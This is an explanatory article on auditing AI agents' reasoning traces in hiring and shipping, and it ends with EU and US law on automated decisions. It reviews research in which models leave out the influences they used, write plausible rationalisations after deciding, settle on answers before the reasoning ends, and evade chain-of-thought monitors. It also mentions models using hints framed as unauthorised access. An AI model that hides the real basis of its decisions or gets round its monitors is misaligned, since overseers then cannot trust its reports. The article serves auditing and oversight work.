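# Auditable reasoning traces for AI agents in hiring and supply chains

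## What a reasoning trace is and what it would mean for one to be faithful

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as querying a database, rejecting a job applicant or booking a carrier. Before and between these actions, the model usually writes text that reads like a person working through a problem. A reasoning trace is the saved record of that text and the reasons the agent gives for each action. A company may want to use it to explain a decision, as it would use a note that a recruiter or freight planner might leave on file. Whether the trace is suitable for that use depends on how the model produces the text and whether the reasons in it are the ones that led to the decision.

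Two invented companies will serve as examples. The first is a wholesaler with four hundred applications for one post as inventory analyst. Its AI agent compares each CV with the job description, decides whether to invite the applicant to an interview, and records the decision in the applicant database. Researchers already test models on this task. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model plays a screening agent that answers yes or no to each CV. It is less clear how many employers let AI make the decision. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies use AI for hiring, but "use" could mean anything from drafting the advertisement to rejecting applicants.

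The other company, an importer, has a container of pump parts on a ship bound for a congested port. Its agent can leave the container on the ship to wait, or send it to a second port and then on by truck or rail. The agent checks the queue, asks carriers for quotes and makes a booking. Its mistakes tend to get noticed because they cost somebody money, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant seldom learns how the hiring agent treated anyone else.

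### From tokens to actions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for every possible next token given the text so far. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes the probabilities for the next one. The pick usually involves chance, so two runs on the same CV can produce different decisions.

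A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce working text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that its models use this text to break down a prompt and consider several approaches. The model produces the chain of thought the same way it produces the answer, token by token. The chain of thought helps because it becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it.

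But the CV is still in the input. When the model writes "yes" or "no", its computation can draw on the written steps, on the CV directly, or on both, so a detail of the CV can change the answer without appearing in the chain of thought.

An agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents such a run as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it observes. For the container, a₀ might be a query about the queue at the port, o₀ the answer "six days", and a₁ a request for a trucking quote. Models can also reason between tool calls, according to OpenAI and to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation page for the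 Claude models. A single booking may therefore come with several stretches of reasoning, each written with different information available. Someone who reads only the last stretch could miss where the agent dropped the rail option.

### Four things that people call "the reasoning"

The raw chain of thought is the text that the model itself wrote and then continued from. Customers often cannot get it. An exception is gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that serve these models to return the raw text unless a request excludes it.

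Customers of the large hosted models get a summary instead. No setting on Anthropic's service returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summary, and many Claude models by default return no readable reasoning, only an encrypted copy for the customer to pass back in later requests. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes its "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. A wholesaler that runs its agent on one of these services and saves "the reasoning" is saving a second model's summary of it, or possibly an empty field. Anthropic states that summaries keep the key ideas, but the wholesaler has no way to check this, and a summary could easily omit half a sentence about a gap in a CV.

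An after-the-fact explanation is produced later still. Suppose a personnel manager asks the agent why it rejected an applicant the day before. The model runs a new computation to write a good answer to the manager's question. Unless the earlier reasoning is still in its input, it has no more information about the decision than any other reader of the file. Asking the agent to include its reasoning in the reply is not a reliable solution, because Anthropic warns that on several recent Claude models the service may refuse requests that try to draw out the model's internal reasoning in the response text.

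The log of actions differs from the trace because the software around the model writes it. A log entry might record that at 14:02 the agent asked one carrier for a quote and received a price of $3,400. Because the log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, it is useful for catching a false account. If the freight agent writes in its trace that it compared three carriers, but the log contains only one request for a quote, the trace is wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" because a trace is a self-report, which becomes more reliable when someone has checked each stated intention against the action and tool result that followed and identified any mismatches.

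### Faithful, plausible, complete, monitorable

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew a distinction that later papers keep citing, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since a person who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. When a panel of recruiters approves of an agent's reasons, it has therefore measured only their plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst combination, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the reasons attached to it.

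Now suppose the wholesaler's agent rejects an applicant and leaves this trace: "The applicant has four years of inventory work; the description asks for five. She knows SQL. She lists no forecasting software, which the description names as desirable. Several other applicants meet every point. No interview." Every sentence is true, so checking the trace against her CV would reveal no errors. But the trace leaves out a two-year break from work, shown on her CV, that decided the outcome. When the break is removed and the rest of the CV stays the same, the agent invites her to interview.

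This trace is plausible but incomplete, because a complete trace includes every factor that affected the decision. The text alone is not enough to determine how faithful it is. If the missing fifth year also affected the decision, the trace is partly faithful. If neither the year nor the software made any difference, the explanation is wrong. A trace that reads "two-year break in employment, so no interview" would be faithful and complete. A personnel manager would find that reason poor, perhaps alarming, but an auditor would learn more from it than from the polished version.

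*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines faithfulness differently. It calls a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound by the standards of good reasoning, the conclusion causally depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. This makes completeness part of faithfulness. It also means that an honest record of a bad reason is not faithful, which is a problem for auditing because auditors are looking for bad reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg are a better guide here because they want explanations of a model's wrong answers to meet the same test as explanations of its right ones. The causal condition is still worth keeping. As Barez and colleagues explain, if one can replace a statement in the argument with its opposite and still get the same answer, the statement was irrelevant.

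Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates what the model did and loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the useful question is how faithful explanations are for a particular task or range of inputs. The wholesaler's traces might be faithful when applicants lack a compulsory licence but much less faithful when applicants are nearly equal.

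*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 for "coverage", meaning that the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to arrive at the same output. Five models scored between 95% and 99% of the maximum on hard science, mathematics and puzzle problems. Coverage is not the same as completeness, because the written reasons can be enough to reach the answer even if something else led the model to it. The trace about the missing fifth year would probably score well, because a reader can get from those sentences to "no interview" without help.

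The same researchers deliberately chose hard problems, which the model needs written steps to solve. They note that on a simple problem, the chain of thought may be a rationalisation unrelated to the real computation. Reading one CV and answering yes or no looks closer to a simple problem. Weighing quotes, delays and a delivery date for a container seems to depend more on the written steps, but both comparisons are guesses until someone tests the agent in question.

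Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. It is the degree to which someone reading the chain of thought can predict a given property of the model's behaviour. Emmons and colleagues focus on predicting dangerous actions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) allows any attribute Y of the model's output, and compares the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the chain of thought with that of the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. For the wholesaler, Y could be "the agent rejects someone who meets every compulsory requirement". If a reviewer can predict this just as well from the CV and job description alone, reading the chain of thought doesn't help.

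A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, an agent might write "unclear fit with the team" whenever it is about to reject someone with a career break. A reviewer who notices this pattern can predict the rejections, even though the phrase misstates the reason for them. A trace can also be faithful without being monitorable, if the model reasons in a shorthand that no human can follow.

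### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test changes one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. To test the two-year gap in the CV, the wholesaler closes it and runs the agent many times on each version, because chance affects each run. If the agent invites the applicant in 2 of 20 runs with the gap and 17 of 20 without it, the gap is affecting the decision. An unverbalised factor is a feature of the input that systematically shifts decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. The gap is one if the same shift appears across many CVs and the traces do not cite the gap as a reason.

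The test works on stated reasons too. The wholesaler can keep the gap in the CV and add forecasting software. If the agent now invites the applicant in 3 runs out of 20, the reason in the trace had little effect, at least while the gap was there. Reasons can interact, so the software might matter a good deal for someone with no gap. The importer could shuffle the order in which the carriers' quotes reach its agent. If the agent keeps booking whichever carrier comes first, "lowest price" was not the reason.

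It is hard to change one detail of a CV and hold the rest fixed. To close an employment gap, someone has to lengthen a job, which adds experience, or shift the dates, which makes the applicant graduate later. Either edit changes a second thing that the agent could be reacting to.

One clear failure is enough to show that a trace left something out, but a pass does not prove the trace faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that proving an explanation method faithful could require checking the entire space of possible inputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the existing tests do not measure faithfulness, because they use only the model's outputs and so check whether those outputs are consistent with one another. The objection is right about the model's inner workings, which nobody can yet read directly as a line of reasoning.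 It matters less to the wholesaler, because if closing the gap changes the decision from no to yes, the applicant lost an interview over the gap.

### What an auditor needs to find out

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy, and to assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of systems that produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of using that evidence to reconstruct and judge what the system did. A company can pay for an audit of a system that is not auditable. For example, if the wholesaler overwrites its job descriptions whenever a post changes, an auditor who arrives in the spring cannot reconstruct what the agent compared a January applicant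 with, even if the traces are well written.

An auditor of either agent asks what happened, why it happened, and whether it was allowed. Nian and colleagues also ask what happened and whether it complied with policy, but they ask who or what was responsible instead of why it happened.

A good log is enough to answer the first question, because it records that the agent opened the CV, compared it with a certain version of the job description and wrote "reject" to the database. The second question is harder to answer because, if the agent rejected the applicant because of the gap, it would have decided otherwise without the gap. The log records only the run that took place, and the trace contains only what the model wrote during that run, so neither shows what the agent would have done without the gap. Pooling thousands of log entries helps somewhat, since it may show that applicants with gaps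 fare worse, but those applicants may also have less experience on average. The only direct test is to rerun the agent with the gap changed and everything else held fixed, which the wholesaler can do only if it kept the inputs and still has access to the same version of the model.

How an auditor answers the third question depends on the rule. Suppose the importer requires a planner's approval for any booking above $5,000. Nian and colleagues call this a structural policy, meaning that a program can check it against the record. The check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record lacks a field needed to decide. Now suppose the wholesaler has a rule that no applicant may lose an interview because of a career break. No field in the log can show whether the agent followed this rule, because it concerns the reason for the rejection. The auditor must first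 use the tests to find out why the applicant was rejected.

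## How closely stated reasoning matches what models do

Researchers have run many thousands of counterfactual tests, but mostly on exam questions, where a feature is easy to add and remove. The feature is usually a hint about the answer.

### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and the model answers, say, B. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model still answers B, the hint had no visible effect and the researcher discards the case. If the model switches to C, someone checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

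*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They attributed answers to authorities, or made the answers to a prompt's sample questions follow a pattern of position. Both features influenced the models' answers, but the models' written explanations didn't mention them.

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the chain of thought instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If it did not, they saw no strong reason to think the text was faithful. Results varied widely by task. They also reported that faithfulness on this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell, but *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this trend came from a single family of models. A trace can pass Lanham's test and fail Turpin's, or the reverse,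 because Lanham's checks whether the written steps affect the answer and Turpin's checks whether something unwritten also does.

Later papers usually start from figures Anthropic published in 2025 for two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. One of the more worrying hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and let the model decide whether to use it. For the group that included this hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

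Anthropic then rewarded models in training for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong option instead. Anthropic cautions that these results may not generalize, because the situations were contrived and the questions were multiple-choice and not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

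Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 10,276 runs, the model changed its answer to match the hint. The share of those runs in which it acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates found in 2025 do not apply to every reasoning model. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did.

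One of Young's side results matters more for record-keeping. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of their answer text. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and the models weren't asked to mention the hint in them. Either way, if the wholesaler saves only the agent's final message, it discards the text most likely to contain an acknowledgement.

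*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 20.7% of responses across 11 models mentioned the hint. This figure is lower than Anthropic's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Mehta's percentage is of all 1,908 trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report.

Mehta also tried to raise the rate. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them brought the rate to 100%, but 68.2% of responses to questions without a hint also reported one. Under this instruction, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and models followed the hints more often. The scoring may exaggerate the false reports, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and may have counted responses that said there was no hint. Still, adding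 "list everything that influenced you" to an agent's instructions would probably produce a longer list in which real influences are hard to pick out.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but that conclusion is too strong because the follow-up question itself mentions hints and the original prompt is still in the model's input. A model could easily answer "yes" whether or not it had noticed the hint the first time.

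Models may be more likely to mention harmful hints than helpful ones. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time and a helpful one less than 2% of the time. The helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the working, so the model has to address the conflict, while a helpful hint agrees with everything else. If so, the two-year gap in the rejected applicant's CV is the sort of factor that goes unmentioned, since it supports the same decision as her missing year of experience.

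Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary questions, which matters for hiring because employers do not plant hints in CVs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. It wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs, and in the example the researchers print, it argued that "south of" means little between continents. Each argument would seem acceptable to a reader who saw only that one.

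Across 4,834 pairs, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In Anthropic's study, the same Claude model left out three-quarters of the hints it used. The results are compatible because the paired questions detect only one influence, a lean towards yes or no, and the researchers applied strict criteria for counting it. They also acknowledge that rewording a question may simply lead a model to recall different facts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran counterfactual experiments on natural prompts and found further cases, including traces that gave no false reason but omitted an important part of the decision.

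### What counts as mentioning a hint

Researchers use software to judge whether each trace acknowledges the hint, because there are thousands to read. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then sent any traces that had no match to a panel of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The overall rates of acknowledgement were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% respectively, and the classifiers differed far more on some kinds of hint.

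| Kind of hint | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the opinion hints, the panel method accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected and rejected two that Claude accepted. Nearly all of these traces mention the opinion, but the classifiers differ on whether the model treats it as a reason or only notes it in passing. The choice of method also affects the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's verdicts. DeepSeek R1 scores 94.8% by the panel method and 74.8% by Claude's verdicts. Anthropic's figure for R1 is 39%, but Anthropic also used a different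 prompt and another version of the model.

Audits should use the stricter reading, which counts a factor as disclosed only if the trace includes it as a reason for the decision. Suppose the wholesaler's agent opens every trace with a summary of the CV, including "no employment listed 2021–2023", and never mentions the gap again. A word search would count the gap as disclosed, but a reader wouldn't learn that it decided the outcome. A buyer can learn little from a supplier's claim that its traces are "90% faithful" until the supplier explains how it counted.

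### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, agree that models leave hints out of their stated reasoning. When they tested three small models, at least 80% of the answers changed by a hint came with no mention of it. They object to calling this unfaithful because a model computes many things in parallel, and an explanation in ordinary sentences has to leave some out. A missing hint may therefore show only that the explanation is incomplete.

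They support this by applying other tests to the traces that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and took a changed answer as a sign that the text had mattered. With the professor hint, the answer changed for roughly 20% to 40% of the failed traces from Llama-3.2-3B, but mostly for under 20% of those from the other two models. In another test, they made a model unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that mattered.

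Their other argument rests on a new metric, faithful@k, which is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. They sample a model 128 times on each question and keep the n samples whose answer moved to the hint. If c of those mention it, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if omissions come from lack of room, the score should climb as k grows, and if they come from real unfaithfulness, it should stay flat. With the professor hint it climbed to almost 0.9 at k = 16 for gemma-3-4b-it, and to less than 0.5 for the two Llama models. With hints in metadata, or in black squares that marked an option, it hardly moved.

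The flat curves show that some hints stay out of the text however often one samples. The rising curves prove less than the paper claims. Suppose the wholesaler's agent rejects an applicant in 20 runs because of the gap and mentions it in two of them. Then faithful@1 is 0.10, faithful@5 is about 0.45 and faithful@16 is about 0.97. The score for a question must rise with k whenever at least one run mentions the reason, whatever caused the omissions, and drawing 16 traces doesn't give any single trace more room.

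The applicant gets one decision, and the wholesaler saves one trace of it, so k is 1 for her. An auditor may well accept that the trace is incomplete rather than false, but a personnel manager relying on it would still have looked at her missing fifth year. The metric does suggest an easy way to look for hidden factors, which is to run the agent many times on the same file and read every trace, since one of them may mention what the saved one left out.

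Zaman and Srivastava also find that a hint can change the steps a model writes, and through them its answer, without being mentioned in the chain of thought. They count this in favour of the chain of thought because it shows that the text affects the answer. But an auditor reading the text could still miss what led to the decision. The gap in the CV might lead the agent to write that the applicant's experience is "thin", and that word might then produce the rejection. The stated reason would have had a real effect, but the trace would not mention the gap. In the version they published in 2026, Zaman and Srivastava claim only that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful, which is fair but does not make the trace sufficient for an audit.

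### When the answer comes before the reasoning ends

A trace reads as though the conclusion came last. Several groups have checked when the model actually settles on it.

The simplest method is to interrupt a model's reasoning and make it answer at once. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after each sentence of the chain of thought. The model's confidence in an answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. On average, this boundary fell nearer the middle of the text than the end, but its position depended heavily on the model. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers used mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only traces in which the written reasoning had helped.

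The researchers then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The later text often contains hedging and rechecking, which had little influence on the answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, translated the model's internal state at each step into probabilities for the next token. They treated the model as committed to an answer once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. Across nine models, this signal matched what the text had revealed so far on only 61.9% of steps. Of the detected mismatches, 58.0% were steps the model wrote after the signal had stopped changing. The measure is crude, because a faithful derivation also states its answer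 at the end, and a mismatch in timing does not necessarily mean that any sentence is false.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and found that the results depended on question difficulty. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the model's internal state far earlier than a monitor could identify it from the text. On hard science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. Scalena and colleagues think the model family matters more than difficulty, while Li and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks but no clear differences between their four main models. Nobody has reconciled these results, so a company would have to test its own agent on its own task.

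A stated reason can still be correct when the model settles on its answer early. An agent could settle on "no" in its first sentence because a compulsory licence is missing, and then write that the licence is missing. The findings matter more for sentences that describe careful checking. If a trace ends with "let me double-check the employment dates" and the same decision follows, the recheck may have played no part in it. But Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking appears almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifts a lot, so some of these passages reflect real reconsideration. If an agent claims to have rechecked a carrier's quote, the importer can check its log to see whether it did.

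### Tasks that need written steps

All the hint tests share a weakness, which is that a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so its written reasoning could contain anything. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures. If a model cannot reach an answer without writing out steps, those steps must contain the information it needs, and a monitor can read them. On such tasks, they measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

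A model may not need written steps to answer a hard question if a hint makes it easy. Anthropic's finding that its models mentioned hints less often on harder questions is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than it appears. A forum post, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, supports Emmons and colleagues and adds that whether a model needs written steps depends on the model as well as the task. A stronger model may work out internally what a weaker one has to write down.

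Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested the argument directly. They asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient, and compared the answers with and without each fact. They treated the chain of thought as necessary if the model, answering without one, gave the right diagnosis less than 1% of the time. Their score starts from the share of answers that must owe something to the fact:

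R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is how often the model gives the answer in question with the fact present, and p₀ how often without it. The monitorability score is the share of those answers whose chain of thought cites the fact as an influence, divided by R and capped at 1.

The wholesaler's agent rejected the applicant in 18 of 20 runs with the gap in her CV (p₁ = 0.90) and in 3 of 20 without it (p₀ = 0.15). R is therefore 0.83, which means the gap influenced at least 83% of the rejections in runs that included it. If three of those 18 rejection traces cite the gap, the score is 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.2. Bürger and colleagues stress that the calculation cannot identify which individual answers the fact influenced. The wholesaler could therefore conclude that the gap influenced most rejections of this CV but be unable to prove that it influenced the one on file.

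In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never cited either, although the model needed them to reach the answer. The researchers also inserted the missing fact at the point where the model had settled on an answer, without changing the earlier text. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and 14% of the effect of the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came through the written steps without being stated in them. Zaman and Srivastava found the same pattern with hints.

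These are small models, none above 31 billion parameters, and the score depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as citing an influence. But one well-measured exception is enough to disprove the claim that necessity guarantees a readable trace. Bürger and colleagues suggest more narrowly that a factor should become visible when the model needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it. The importer's agent may have to add port fees, trucking and storage over several lines, so those costs would probably show, but it can apply a mild preference for a familiar carrier without writing anything about it.

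The necessity argument offers the wholesaler no protection at all, because its agent can nearly always answer yes or no without writing anything first.

### Scores for monitorability, and newer models

Developers increasingly publish a score for how well a monitor can read their models' chains of thought. Most follow a method by Guan and colleagues, which Bürger and colleagues describe. The method covers three kinds of property: whether something influenced the answer, which steps the model took, and features of the output, such as whether it cheats on a coding task.

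The usual score is g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains it as the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) multiplied by its specificity (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 70% of innocent ones scores 0.63. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it even if the traces don't change.

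Scoring choices also affect the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one batch of responses to find questions on which an intervention works and a fresh batch to compute the score, because reusing the first batch would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect. Bürger and colleagues do not measure specificity because they can rarely be sure that a fact had no influence. They concede that a model could then score perfectly by citing every fact it was given. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by an intervention only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. If an agent marked an applicant down for a gap but still invited them, the gap's effect would not count.

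A model's reasoning can be harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra better able to control its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI adds that its evidence on evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade them, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. These findings don't measure how Astra would explain a rejected CV, but they do mean that a company that tested its agent's traces on one model has to test them again when the supplier replaces it. The trend is also not uniform. The Beam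 report finds its model level with a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on tasks about which steps the model took.

### From an agent's reasoning to its action

An agent may state a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or it may do something other than what it stated. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two mismatches by having agents play poker, where software can estimate the odds and compute a reference action for every hand.

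The agents nearly always did what they said they would. When they wrote their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang's software extracted the decision from free text instead, it reported contradictions in 26% of cases for Haiku and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of these were the software's reading errors, because the agents mentioned several possible moves before choosing one. The wholesaler and the importer can avoid this problem by making their agents write each decision in a fixed form.

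The link between reasoning and decision was much weaker. In a second experiment, the agents also wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the odds on offer and the rule they were applying. In about a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could analyse, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and restated a rule to raise above roughly 22%, but called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such departures, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's analysable errors.

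The importer could easily have the same problem. Suppose its rule is to send the container to the second port whenever that saves more than $2,000. The agent calculates a saving of $3,500, restates the rule, and leaves the container on the ship, saying congestion "may ease". The log matches the stated decision, so a reviewer who checks only whether the agent did what it announced will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reviewer has to apply the rule to the agent's figures and compare the result with its decision. Even then, only a counterfactual test would show whether something else, such as the order of the quotes, had influenced the decision.

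## What the law requires employers to record and explain

The law requires the wholesaler to keep certain records of what its agent does, tell applicants certain things, and avoid discriminating against them. These duties are separate. The wholesaler could log every step its agent takes and still turn away a disproportionate number of older applicants, or treat everybody fairly and still break the law by never telling applicants that software had read their CVs.

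The duties vary by place, so suppose the post is open to applicants in the EU and in several US states. The importer can mostly ignore this part of the law, because it gives people a right to an explanation of decisions about them, and the importer's decisions are mostly about containers. However, drivers and warehouse workers have rights when software manages them.

### How much of the decision the agent makes

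Most of these laws apply only when software plays a large enough part in a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

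Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

The wholesaler's agent rejects people without human review, so Article 22 covers its rejections. It is less clear whether the article applies when a recruiter approves each rejection with a click. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when another company drew strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Arguably, the same goes for an agent whose recommendations a recruiter almost always accepts. But that case involved two companies, and a recruiter who reads every CV and sometimes overrules the agent has a good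 argument that the decision is hers.

The click makes less difference in Colorado, where the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" an employment decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending applicants. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, the National Law Review reports, and it covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces Colorado's 2024 AI law, so older guides to "the Colorado AI Act" describe duties that employers no longer have to prepare for.

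The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) has a similar test. It covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, that is, a factor that meaningfully alters the outcome.

Colorado exempts the use of software to summarise or organise information for a human if the software makes no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. An employer could easily rely on this exemption by mistake. Suppose the wholesaler's agent only summarises each CV, and a recruiter decides. If the summary calls an applicant's experience "thin" and recruiters tend to reject people with thin experience, the agent has arguably made an inference that influenced the decision. The attorney general may issue rules on what counts as material influence, which could settle cases like this one.

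### The procedure "actually applied"

When GDPR Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request, and the controller normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 also require the controller to provide such information unprompted.

The main judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

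The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false. CK was in a similar position to the applicant whose trace attributes the rejection to a missing fifth year of experience, but CK could tell something was wrong because a person with very good credit would not expect to be turned down over €10.

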